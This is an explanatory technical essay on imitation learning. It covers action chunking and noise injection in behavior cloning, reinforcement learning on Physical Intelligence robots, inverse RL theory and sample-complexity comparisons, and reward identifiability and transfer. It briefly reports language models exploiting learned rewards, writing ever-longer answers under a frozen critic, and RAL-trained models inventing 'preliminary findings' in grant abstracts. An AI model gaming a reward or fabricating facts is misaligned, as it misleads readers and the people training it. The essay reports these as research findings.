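*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two remedies roboticists were already using.

In action chunking, the policy observes the state, predicts a series of actions and carries out several of them before observing the state again. If the system is stable by itself, small deviations fade during the chunk even without new observations, and the policy has fewer opportunities to make them worse by reacting badly. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the policy's error when running the system is at most a constant multiple of its error on the recorded demonstrations, whatever the horizon. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the system's stability constants, so fairly short chunks can suffice.

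Policies trained on 100 recorded runs of a difficult simulated tool-hanging task succeeded much more often when the robot carried out several actions at a time instead of one. Predicting a long series of actions but using only the first helped much less. Success fell again when the robot carried out too many actions at a time. With 32, it acted for about a second and a half without responding to new observations.

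Chunking made performance much worse in HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure. HalfCheetah has no low-level controller to stabilize it, unlike the tool-hanging robot, whose controller steers its hand to each commanded position. Errors therefore grow during each chunk, while the policy receives no new observations.

For systems like HalfCheetah, the remedy is to add random noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations, but record the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, and the recordings show how the expert brings it back. DAgger would collect the same kind of recoveries, but here the expert only has to provide data once, and an unfinished policy never takes control. Zhang and colleagues prove that this removes the exponential growth when dynamics and policies are smooth, if the data also includes demonstrations without noise.

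In HalfCheetah, with runs of 300 steps, adding enough noise improved cloning considerably and made it perform as well as DAgger, which used five rounds of data collection. In Humanoid, a simulated human figure, noise helped reliably, while DAgger sometimes did worse. Recording the intended action was essential, because strong noise ruined the policy when the researchers recorded the noisy action instead.

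The experts in these experiments were trained networks that could respond to disturbances instantly. People may not control a constantly twitching robot arm as well, and Zhang and colleagues caution that uniform noise may not suit very dexterous work.

### How robots learn in 2026

Cloning is the standard starting point for general-purpose robots. Many of them run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in words into movements. *RL²-VLA* (2026) describes how developers typically train these models to make the demonstrated chunks of actions as probable as possible. This is cloning with log loss. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence call behavior cloning the dominant paradigm for general-purpose robot manipulation. The model they use predicts 50 actions, or one second of movement, and the robot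 carries out about 20 of them before the model predicts again from new images.

Much of the detailed evidence on what reinforcement learning adds comes from this company's tests of its own models. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) started with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then had robots practice folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. A person marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and each step before success subtracted 1 point, so faster successes scored higher. The researchers used these results to train a second model to predict how many steps remained. They used its predictions to label each action as better or worse than a threshold, trained the policy to predict actions given their labels, and then ran it with the label set to "better." This more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure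 rate when folding diverse laundry and making espresso.

The robots' training also included a form of DAgger, in which human operators watched some of the attempts and took over when the robot made a mistake. Physical Intelligence explains that these corrections cover situations missing from the original demonstrations. But Amin and colleagues caution against relying on corrections alone, because taking over is disruptive, the quality of the corrections varies even among experts, and operators can't do much to improve subtler qualities such as overall speed. These operators therefore didn't meet the assumption behind DAgger's guarantee, which is that the expert always gives the right answer.

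Reinforcement learning can also improve just the hardest few seconds of a task. Xu and colleagues left the large cloned model unchanged and trained a small network to adjust its actions, penalizing large changes. A person again judged each attempt a success or a failure. Within a few hours of practice, the success rate for inserting a screw rose from 20% to 65%. The robot did the hardest parts of the four tasks up to three times as fast, and on some tasks it became faster than people operating it by remote control. The small network could learn from a reward for success because the cloned policy already succeeded sometimes.

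Practice on real robots is slow, and failed attempts cause wear. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), standard reinforcement learning, which updates the policy continually from fresh experience, often needs many attempts with large models and can be unstable. The survey describes collecting experience in batches as an alternative, which is how Amin and colleagues trained their robots.

Cloning can then copy behavior that reinforcement learning has found. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a general model to predict actions from a mixture of demonstrations, failed attempts and recordings of robots that had improved through reinforcement learning. Copying all of these without distinction would produce mediocre behavior, so the researchers gave the model a description of each recording, including its speed, a human quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. At run time,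 they ask for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a summary of the results, reports that this single model matches the success rates of separate models specialized through reinforcement learning for laundry, espresso and boxes, and is sometimes faster.

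## Recovering a reward from demonstrations: method, data needs and results

Behavior cloning needs only recorded demonstrations, while inverse reinforcement learning (inverse RL) also needs an environment where it can test each candidate reward by training a policy on it. The benefit of this extra work isn't obvious, because the two methods can end up minimizing the same loss when they choose from the same policies. Any reduction in the number of demonstrations needed must then come from something other than the loss.

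### A game between a reward and a policy

Suppose a learner drives too close to the car in front when it merges. A program searches a set of candidate rewards for one that gives the expert's recorded merges a high total and the learner's merges a low one. That reward might include a penalty for following too closely. The learner retrains on it and starts to keep its distance, but brakes too hard. The program adds a penalty for hard braking, and the learner retrains again. The search and retraining repeat until no candidate reward separates the learner's driving from the expert's.

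Swamy and colleagues describe this as a game in which one player chooses the policy π and the other chooses the reward r:

min over π, max over r of [ J(expert, r) − J(π, r) ]

Here J(π, r) is the expected total reward of policy π under reward r, so the difference is the expert's lead over the learner. The reward player tries to make the lead large, and the policy player tries to make it small. If the true reward is among the candidates, the learner's regret can't be more than the largest lead, even if nobody knows which candidate is the true one.

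The simplest form is apprenticeship learning, which Abbeel and Ng introduced in 2004. The reward is a weighted sum of features. Suppose that over ten merges the expert averages 1 second of close following and 2 hard brakes, while the learner averages 4 seconds and 6 hard brakes. The differences are 3 and 4. If the squares of the weights can add up to at most 1, the reward that best separates the two drivers has weights of −0.6 and −0.8. The expert's lead is then

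0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5,

which is also the straight-line distance between the two sets of averages, √(3² + 4²). The learner therefore closes the gap by matching the expert's averages. It can do so and still drive differently, for instance by doing all its hard braking in a single merge.

If the program compared the expert only with the latest policy, the search could go in circles, with the learner fixing its braking but losing what it had learned about distance. One of the players therefore has to take earlier rounds into account. In most algorithms, the reward player does this by looking for a reward that separates the expert from all the policies so far. In others, the policy player does it by training on an average of all the rewards so far.

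### Entropy and the main algorithms

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so it fits any recordings. The usual remedy is to add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective as follows, with a few changes of notation:

min over r, max over π of [ J(π, r) + α · entropy(π) − average total reward of the demonstrations under r ]

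The signs are the reverse of those in the game above because this formula measures the learner's lead over the expert. The policy tries to increase the lead, and the reward tries to reduce it. The number α sets the size of the bonus. As long as α is above zero, each reward has exactly one best policy:

π(a | s) = exp( [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / α )

Q(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a in state s and following the same policy afterward, including later entropy bonuses. V(s) is the value of the state before the agent picks an action. If the only options are braking and accelerating, and braking is worth 1 point more, the policy brakes 73% of the time with α = 1 and 99.3% with α = 0.2. A reward of zero now gives a policy that acts completely at random, which fits a competent driver's recordings badly.

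Maximum-entropy inverse RL, introduced by Brian Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, adds this entropy bonus to rewards built from features. It picks the most random policy that matches the expert's average features, so it assumes as little as possible about what the features leave out.

Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL (Ho and Ermon, 2016), doesn't need a list of features. A neural network learns to classify pairs of state and action as the expert's or the learner's, and the learner earns a high reward when the network classifies its behavior as the expert's. If a pair is three times as common in the expert's driving as in the learner's, an ideal classifier would give a 0.75 probability that it came from the expert. Once the learner matches the expert, that probability is 0.5 for every pair, so every action earns the same reward. GAIL is therefore mainly a way to get a policy.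 The other forms do produce a reward, though usually many rewards fit the same recordings.

### The cost of practice

Each round of the game requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem, which is the main extra work compared with cloning. Swamy and colleagues prove that in the worst case the amount of practice needed grows exponentially with the horizon H, because the learner may have to try nearly every sequence of actions. With two actions to choose from at each step, there are about a million sequences of 20 steps and about 10³⁰ of 100 steps.

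The recordings can help here too, because they show which states a good policy visits often. Swamy and colleagues start the learner's practice runs from states in the demonstrations, such as halfway through a recorded merge. The practice needed then grows only polynomially with the horizon. However, a learner that always starts from the expert's states doesn't see the consequences of its own earlier mistakes, and in the worst case its regret again grows with the square of the horizon. Their practical algorithm therefore starts some runs from the expert's states and others from the usual starting states. On simulated control tasks, it learned with less practice than standard inverse RL. Starting a run halfway through a merge is easy in a simulator but hardly possible with a real car.

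Practice can also teach the learner to depart from what the expert did. In Swamy and colleagues' three-row world, the agent should stay in the top two rows, and the expert keeps to the middle row. Suppose the learner sometimes moves down by mistake on the second step. Cloning copies the expert and goes straight on the first step, so the mistake leaves the agent in the bottom row for the rest of the run. A learner that practices can discover that moving up first is safer, because the mistake then only takes it back to the middle row.

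### The same loss as cloning

Cloning usually minimizes log loss, which is low when the policy gives high probability to the expert's actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that entropy-regularized inverse RL minimizes the same quantity. The argument is short when the system is deterministic, meaning that each action leads to one certain next state. By the formula for the best policy, the log loss on one recorded step, multiplied by α, is

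α · log( 1 / π(a | s) ) = V(s) − Q(s, a).

If action a leads to state s′, then Q(s, a) is the immediate reward r(s, a) plus V(s′), and the loss on the step is V(s) − V(s′) − r(s, a). When these losses are added up over a run, the value of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. This leaves

α · (log loss of the run) = V(s₁) − (total reward of the run).

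V(s₁) is the highest value, including the entropy bonus, that any policy can reach from the starting state, so the right-hand side is the inverse RL objective for that run. If a candidate reward minimizes this objective, its optimal policy has the lowest log loss among the optimal policies for all candidate rewards.

In a system with chance, Q(s, a) contains the average of V over all possible next states, while a recording contains only one of them. The difference is due to luck, such as whether a truck slowed down and opened a gap. It averages out to zero over unlimited data, so the equivalence still holds for the population of all possible runs, but not exactly for a finite set of recordings. The starting state also counts as chance, so the exact result doesn't strictly cover recorded merges that begin in different traffic.

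The equivalence also holds in the other direction. Any set of policies can be turned into a set of rewards by defining r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) for each policy π. Inverse RL over these rewards gives the same answer as cloning over the policies, even with finite data and randomness in the system. In this sense, cloning is inverse RL with a set of rewards as large as the set of policies.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a faster rate of learning than earlier results did. They measure how much the learner's expected log loss per run exceeds the expert's. For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, they prove that this excess falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, down to whatever error remains because no candidate reward fits the expert exactly. Earlier results for inverse RL gave a rate of 1/√n, at which halving the error takes four times as much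 data rather than twice as much. In the simplest case, when the system is deterministic and the expert exactly follows the best policy for one of the candidate rewards, the excess is about d/(2n) once n is large. For example, with ten features and 1,000 demonstrations, the excess is about 0.005.

But cloning also has a rate of order d/n if the log-probabilities of its policies are built from d features in a similar way, so the 1/n result removes a disadvantage of inverse RL without giving it an advantage over cloning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, leaving computation aside, inverse RL is preferable when a reward with few parameters fits the expert but the policy is hard to describe directly, and that cloning is preferable in the opposite case.

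The case for inverse RL is therefore narrower than Ng and Russell's presupposition suggests. A small set of candidate rewards leaves the learner fewer policies to choose between. In Abbeel and Ng's grid world, 64 weights determine the whole policy, whereas log|Π| is about 22,700 for a learner that considers every possible policy. But to turn the weights into a policy, the learner has to know how the grid works, either from practice or from a model. The saving in demonstrations also depends on the expert behaving as if it were maximizing one of the candidate rewards.

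Inverse RL also doesn't have to copy everything the expert does. If the true reward is among the candidates, it is enough for the learner to do as well as the expert under all of them, even if it drives differently in ways that don't affect any candidate reward.

With linear rewards, the min-max objective is convex, so a search can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best. The other objective, log loss over the matching policies, isn't convex in general when the system involves chance, but it may make better use of the data in that case. Nobody knows whether one algorithm can be computationally efficient and also need as few demonstrations as possible. These results are all theoretical, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave testing on practical problems to others.

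### How many demonstrations each method needs

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compare how many demonstrations the two methods need. Their algorithm, MB-AIL, plays the game described above, but also learns a model of the environment from its practice runs and uses it to plan. When several models fit the data about equally well, MB-AIL uses the one that predicts the most reward, which leads it to try actions whose results are uncertain.

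Let ε be the regret a designer is willing to accept, with the total reward of a run between 0 and 1. For a deterministic expert in a system with chance, the bounds are of the order of

log|Π| / ε for cloning, and

σ² log N_R / ε² for inverse RL.

N_R is roughly the number of meaningfully different candidate rewards, and σ² is the variance of the expert's total reward across runs. Cloning only has to match the expert's actions, and a deterministic expert always takes the same action in a given state. Inverse RL has to match the average outcome of those actions, which it can only estimate from a limited number of runs. With n runs, the error of that estimate is about σ/√n, so reducing it to ε takes about σ²/ε² runs.

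Suppose log|Π| = 1,000 and log N_R = 10. If we ignore σ² and the constants, the two methods need the same number of demonstrations when 1,000/ε = 10/ε², which gives ε = 0.01.

| Regret allowed (ε) | Cloning | Inverse RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

Inverse RL needs more data when the designer requires a regret below 0.01. A small set of rewards lets the learner find a roughly correct solution quickly, but reducing the remaining regret takes a lot of data because the recorded demonstrations vary randomly.

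However, the crossover depends heavily on the variance. If total reward typically varies by 0.1 from run to run, σ² is 0.01, and the two methods need the same number of demonstrations at a regret of about 0.0001 instead. Inverse RL would then need fewer demonstrations for most purposes.

Cloning has this advantage at small errors only when the expert is deterministic and the system isn't. If both are deterministic, inverse RL needs about (log N_R)/ε demonstrations. In the example, this is 100 times fewer than cloning needs at every level of regret. If the expert acts partly at random, both bounds grow with 1/ε², and inverse RL again needs 100 times fewer demonstrations.

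These are upper bounds, so less data may be enough. Li and colleagues interpret the gap between 1/ε and 1/ε² as a fundamental difference between the methods. But their list of earlier results includes an adversarial method, MB-TAIL, that needs only order 1/ε for a deterministic expert when the states can be listed in a table, so it may be possible to improve on 1/ε² in other settings too. The comparison also leaves out practice runs. MB-AIL's bound on these is at least of order 1/ε², or 10,000 runs at the crossover, and it is higher for environments that are hard to model.

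Li and colleagues also tested the methods on simulated walking robots with 64 demonstrations each. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, cloning earned 79% of the expert's reward, GAIL 89% and MB-AIL 96%. In Walker2d, the results were 58%, 81% and 90%. The gap between cloning and MB-AIL was largest in Humanoid, where cloning earned 6%, GAIL 27% and MB-AIL 99%.

Recovering a reward clearly beat plain cloning here, but the experiment doesn't show that the reward was the cause. Cloning was the only method that couldn't practice in the simulator, and the tasks have continuous actions, where its errors can grow fastest. Zhang and colleagues made cloning much more reliable in Humanoid by adding noise to the expert's actions, without learning a reward, but Li and colleagues didn't include that remedy. The simulated physics is also deterministic apart from small differences at the start, so the results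 don't test the case where cloning has a theoretical advantage.

### Language models: when the demonstrations leave out the thinking

A language model's environment takes almost no compute to simulate. Each new token is added to the existing text, so the environment is deterministic once the question is fixed, and practicing means writing answers. Inverse RL should therefore be nearly equivalent to behavioral cloning. If it does better than supervised fine-tuning, the reason should be which policies each method can reach, how well it searches them, or what extra information it gets.

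*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) derives its method, RARO, from maximum likelihood. Models now often write out their reasoning before answering, but most expert datasets contain only the answers. Calculating the probability that a model gives an expert's answer would mean summing over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are far too many. RARO avoids this sum by learning a reward. In the derivation, each update raises the reward of the expert's answers and lowers the reward of the model's own, and then the model trains on the new reward.

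The reward comes from a critic, which is the same language model in a second role. The critic receives a question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, and has to pick the expert's or declare a tie. The policy receives a reward when the critic picks the policy's answer, and a smaller one for a tie.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate critic in its method, RAL. The critic takes one answer at a time and estimates the probability that it came from the reference set. The reward is that probability, or zero if the answer is badly formatted.

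The table compares both methods with supervised fine-tuning on the same expert answers. The models are from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the number before "B" is the size in billions of parameters.

| Method | Model | Task and measure | Fine-tuning | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARO | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Countdown: make 24 from four numbers, % correct | 40.7 | 54.4 |
| RARO | Qwen2.5 7B | DeepMath: math problems, % correct | 42.3 | 57.5 |
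| RARO | Qwen2.5 7B | Poetry: % preferred to the expert's poem | 5.9 | 25.0 |
| RAL | Qwen3 0.6B | Multiplying four-digit numbers, % correct | 0.5 | 94.9 |
| RAL | Qwen3 1.7B | Countdown written as code, score out of 100 | 44.9 | 87.8 |
| RAL | Qwen3 8B | Chemical formula from a molecule's structure, % correct | 94.5 | 81.6 |
| RAL | Qwen3 32B | Grant abstracts: % mistaken for the real one by AI judges | 4 | 35 |

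Recovering a reward beat fine-tuning in six of the seven rows, often by a wide margin. But in most of these comparisons, only the RAL model could write out its working before answering. Bou and colleagues turned thinking off when they tested the fine-tuned models on the multiplication, code and chemistry tasks. A very small model can't be expected to multiply 4,729 by 8,316 without intermediate steps. With thinking turned on, the fine-tuned models might have scored much higher, or they might not, since their training examples contained no thinking.

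Cai and colleagues' results also suggest that thinking accounts for much of the difference. On Countdown, the fine-tuned model scored 40.7% however much text it could write. RARO scored 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) and 61.3% with a limit of 4,096. On DeepMath, the 7B model scored 44.2% before any of this training, so fine-tuning on bare answers made it slightly worse.

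To add reasoning to the fine-tuning data, Cai and colleagues had the original model write an explanation for each expert answer, then trained on the explanation and answer together. This method reached 48.6% on DeepMath with the 7B model, still 9 points below RARO, and only 12.5% on Countdown. The explanations were probably poor, because the model that wrote them could solve only 2% of the Countdown problems.

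On chemical formulas, fine-tuning beat RAL by 13 points. It also beat the 67.9% reached by training on a reward that a program calculated from the correct formula. Bou and colleagues suggest this task may depend less on explicit reasoning. If so, a model could learn the answers directly, and discovering a chain of reasoning through reinforcement learning wasn't worth the effort.

A critic can also bring in knowledge that fine-tuning lacks. On the Countdown code task, RAL scored 71.8 with a critic the same size as the policy and 87.8 with a critic of 32 billion parameters. The larger critic was almost 20 times the size of the policy, so the second result doesn't compare copying and rewards on equal information. RARO's critic gets no help from a larger model, but it sees the expert's answer next to the policy's. For a math problem, it could learn to do little more than check whether the two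 answers agree.

Poems and grant abstracts have no correct answer to check. GPT-5 compared models' poems with the expert's, and RARO's poems won four times as often as the fine-tuned model's. For the abstracts, Bou and colleagues gave each model the title of a real grant from the US National Institutes of Health. Evaluators then saw the real and generated abstracts side by side and had to identify the generated one. People with or working toward a biomedical PhD were wrong 55% of the time with RAL's abstracts, and 21% to 37% of the time with those of three frontier models. They didn't evaluate the fine-tuned model's abstracts. Passing for a real abstract is also very close to what RAL trains a model to do. RAL's later abstracts refer to preliminary findings, which the model must have made up, since it had only the title.

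### When the demonstrations include the reasoning

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning can copy this reasoning directly, so the comparison is fairer. The tasks were school math problems (GSM8K), questions from many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) and medical questions (MedReason). The critic in their method, R-AIRL, can score only the end of an answer, every fifteenth token or every token. These are the percentages of correct answers for fine-tuning, followed by R-AIRL with a score only at the end:

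| Model | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1 → 85.8 | 48.1 → 48.5 | 65.4 → 67.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 → 80.6 | 47.2 → 43.3 | 79.5 → 77.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 76.6 → 90.4 | 53.9 → 55.6 | 67.4 → 68.9 |

R-AIRL won in seven of the nine cases. Its gains on GSM8K were large for all three models. On the other two tasks, Llama did worse and the other two models gained less than 2 points, which is within the uncertainty of about 2 points on each score.

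Fanconi and colleagues also used the expert's final answers to train the critic, labeling the policy's reasoning as good if it reached the same answer as the expert and bad if it didn't. They added expert reasoning with deliberate errors to the bad examples, so that the critic couldn't succeed just by recognizing the expert's style. Fine-tuning uses the same answers, but only as text to copy. On GSM8K, where answers are numbers, R-AIRL closely resembles ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key, which may explain why the gains were concentrated there.

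More detailed rewards were less reliable. With a reward for every token, Qwen2.5 got 38.4% on GSM8K, far less than with fine-tuning. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the critic's mistakes on single tokens, which make the reward noisy.

Unlike cloning, R-AIRL produces a separate reward, which is useful even where the policy is no better. Fanconi and colleagues had each trained model write 16 answers per question and kept the one with the highest reward. This beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings, and it raised Qwen3's score on MMLU-Pro from 55.6% to 62.1%. The reward can also help find errors. When the researchers planted a single mistake in a correct solution, the sharpest drop in the Llama critic's reward was within seven tokens of the mistake 81% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

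### A small reward with few or many demonstrations

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) tested a much simpler reward. Despite the title, the demonstrations came from other AI models. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 answered users' requests in one style for adults and another for children. The method, PARED, reduces each answer to eight numbers: its length, five numbers for its topics, and two scores from another model, Gemma 3 27B, for helpfulness and harmlessness. A classifier with 44 weights for each audience learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's answers, and its output is the reward.

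The policy was Qwen2.5 3B. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, leaving out ties.

| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.9 | 79.0 |
| PARED | 64.6 | 72.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 65.5 | 85.8 |

PARED did better than copying when there were few demonstrations and worse when there were many. One would expect this if a small set of rewards is quick to learn but can't capture everything in the demonstrations. With more data, using both methods worked best.

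However, the helpfulness and harmlessness scores give PARED information that isn't in the demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues also trained the original model on the average of those two scores, without learning a reward from the demonstrations. That model won 72.4% of its comparisons, about the same as PARED with 4,000 demonstrations. The learned weights mattered after fine-tuning, when training on the two scores alone lowered the win rate to 73.8% and PARED raised it to 85.8%.

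The results changed with other models and data. With Gemma 3 4B, neither fine-tuning (50.1%) nor PARED alone (51.7%) clearly improved on the original model. Doing both gave 61.8%, but fine-tuning followed by training on the two scores gave 75.9%. On UltraFeedback, another set of requests, Qwen2.5 3B did best with PARED alone, although there were again 4,000 demonstrations. PARED gave 71.7% and fine-tuning gave 56.1%.

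Two of the language-model studies show why the reward has to keep changing as the policy improves. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write paper abstracts like those in a biomedical collection, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as a fixed critic. The reward rose steadily, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With a critic that learned alongside the policy, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical and their topics stayed varied. The learning critic was a different model, though, so updating may not explain the whole difference.

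Wiliński and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by using the same classifier with and without updates. When first fitted, the classifier gave a positive weight to length, so longer answers tended to earn more reward. With the weights then frozen, the fine-tuned policy learned to write longer answers, and their average length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. It won 58.1% of its comparisons, well below fine-tuning alone. With regular updates, answers stayed near 650 tokens and the policy won 85.8%.

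Removing length, one of the eight features, prevented most of the harm, and the frozen reward then did almost as well as the updated one (83.7% and 84.6%). Leaving out length also reversed the result in the table for 4,000 demonstrations. PARED alone then won 84.6% of its comparisons, compared with 79.0% for fine-tuning, so on this task recovering a reward beat copying only when length was excluded.

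## Whether a recovered reward carries over to new situations

A reward inferred from demonstrations may not carry over to new situations, because many rewards explain the same behavior. Suppose a driver crosses the same bridge to work every day. If the bridge closes, a machine that only copies the route gets stuck, but one that knows the driver's true reward can find another way to work. This is the intuition behind calling a reward "robust" and "transferable". However, a machine that has to infer the reward from recorded drives could recover a different one that fits every drive across the open bridge but leads to very different behavior once the bridge closes.

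### Many rewards for one behavior

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* identified a key issue, which is that many different rewards can fit the same behavior. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. The entropy bonus used in most inverse RL methods rules out this reward unless the demonstrator acts at random.

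The bonus doesn't remove potential shaping. To shape a reward, pick any number Φ(s), called the potential, for each state s, and define

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Each step adds the potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Along a run these terms cancel, so every route from the same starting point gains or loses the same amount. Ng and two colleagues showed in 1999 that the best policies therefore stay the same.

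In the table, the driver earns 10 for the last leg into the office and loses 2 for taking the longer ring road. The shaped reward uses a potential of 10 at the bridge and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 1.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turn toward the bridge | 0 | 10 |
| Drive from the bridge to the office | 10 | 0 |
| Turn onto the ring road | −2 | −2 |
| Drive from the ring road to the office | 10 | 10 |

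The bridge route earns 10 and the ring road earns 8 under both the true reward and the shaped reward, so even a driver who chooses partly at random behaves identically under the two. Now the bridge closes, and turning toward it ends the trip at a dead end. The dead end earns 0 under the true reward, so the driver takes the ring road, but it earns 10 under the shaped reward, so an agent trained on that reward drives to the closed bridge.

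In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that if an expert maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus, the rewards that fit its behavior are exactly the shaped versions of the true reward, with one free number per state. If Abbeel and Ng's grid had a separate reward for every cell and direction, the reward would consist of 65,536 numbers, and even unlimited demonstrations would leave 16,384 degrees of freedom, one per cell. Abbeel and Ng described the reward with 64 weights instead, which leaves much less room for shaping.

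Shaping does no harm while the environment stays the same, so the "robust" claim is safer than the "transferable" one. After a slip, the best recovery under a shaped reward is the same as under the true reward. But this is only useful if the recordings contain information about the state the agent slipped into. If the expert never visited that state, the state's reward could be almost any value that wouldn't have drawn the expert there. The learner then estimates the reward from features the state shares with states the expert did visit.

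### Telling goals from mistakes

So far the driver has been good at getting what they want, apart from random slips, but real people also make systematic mistakes. A driver who misses the same exit every Friday may be tired or may prefer the longer road.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p. Without assumptions about the planner, every reward fits the observed policy, because some planner produces π for every reward. So whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward that fits the evidence.

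Preferring simple explanations usually solves problems of this kind, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three of the simplest explanations of any policy are absurd:

- The person wants nothing (R is zero) and acts this way regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action they in fact take and 0 for any other, and always picks the highest immediate reward.
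- The person gets −1 for each action they take and 0 for any other, and always picks the lowest immediate reward.

Each program is only slightly longer than one that describes the policy alone, and no explanation can be much shorter than a program for the policy. A sensible explanation also has to specify how forgetful the person is, what distracts them and by how much, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer, but they state this as a conjecture.

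A related result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse both the sign of the reward in the sensible explanation and the planner's response to it, the driver hates arriving at work but systematically fails to avoid it. This explanation is about as simple as the original and predicts the same behavior, so watching the driver in more cities doesn't rule it out.

People often judge each other's goals and mistakes in similar ways, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behavior. For example, assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would exclude the reversed reward, but not the reward function that rewards people for whatever they do.

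Inverse RL algorithms assume much more, typically that the expert is rational apart from some noise. In a common version of this assumption, the better an action is, the more likely the expert is to choose it, according to a fixed formula. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that an algorithm using this version is guaranteed to recover a reward that ranks policies correctly only if its sole error is about the amount of noise. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an expert who habitually forgets exits.

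### No guarantee after a small change

Skalse and Abate also proved that transfer can fail even when the model of the expert is exactly right and the observer knows the expert's policy perfectly. If the dynamics change, even in a single state, there is no guarantee that a recovered reward will carry over. Some of the rewards that fit the expert in the old environment differ in the new one by the maximum possible amount on a scale that measures how differently two rewards rank policies.

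They illustrate this with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right is equally likely to land directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these landings, and another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the expert behaves the same under either. If the floor stops being slippery, going right gives 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

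A change in discounting has a similar effect. In another of their examples, an agent can go straight to its destination or stop at an intermediate state on the way. Shaping adds γX to the reward for reaching the intermediate state and subtracts X from the reward for leaving it. With γ = 0.9 and X = 1,000, the agent gains 900 at the first step and loses 1,000 at the second, which is worth 900 after discounting, so the two cancel. If γ then changes to 0.91, the gain is still 900 but the loss is worth 910, so the detour becomes 10 points less attractive. With a large enough X, even a tiny change in γ can produce a distortion of any size.

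The theorem on dynamics assumes that the reward may depend on which state the agent reaches, and that the expert's behavior depends only on the average reward of each action. The theorem on discounting assumes that potential shaping leaves the expert's behavior unchanged, and that the choice of action affects what happens next in at least one state. The standard models of an expert, whether perfectly rational or noisy, satisfy the conditions on behavior. Both theorems also assume that every possible reward is a candidate.

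These worst-case results show that a badly misleading reward fits the evidence, but not how often an algorithm would choose one. They can also fail to apply when the designer knows more about the reward. For example, if the designer knows that only one transition earns any reward, no two candidates differ by shaping, so the theorem on discounting doesn't apply. Skalse and Abate also suggest that if the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm looks for simple rewards, the recovered reward may be close to the true one with high probability. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because here the algorithm is given the planner and uses simplicity only to choose the reward.

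### Demonstrations in different environments

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more encouraging result about small changes. They assume an expert with an entropy bonus and limit the size of the candidate rewards, which can depend only on the state and action. A reward recovered from one environment then works approximately in nearby ones. Apart from errors in fitting the expert, the regret is at most of order

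D² sin² θ,

where D is the largest distance between two candidate rewards. The angle θ measures how much the shaping changes that are invisible in one environment differ from those that are invisible in the other, and it shrinks to zero as the environments become alike. Skalse and Abate put no limit on D, and they compare rankings of policies instead of points lost. So a slightly different environment may reverse the ranking of two policies without costing many points.

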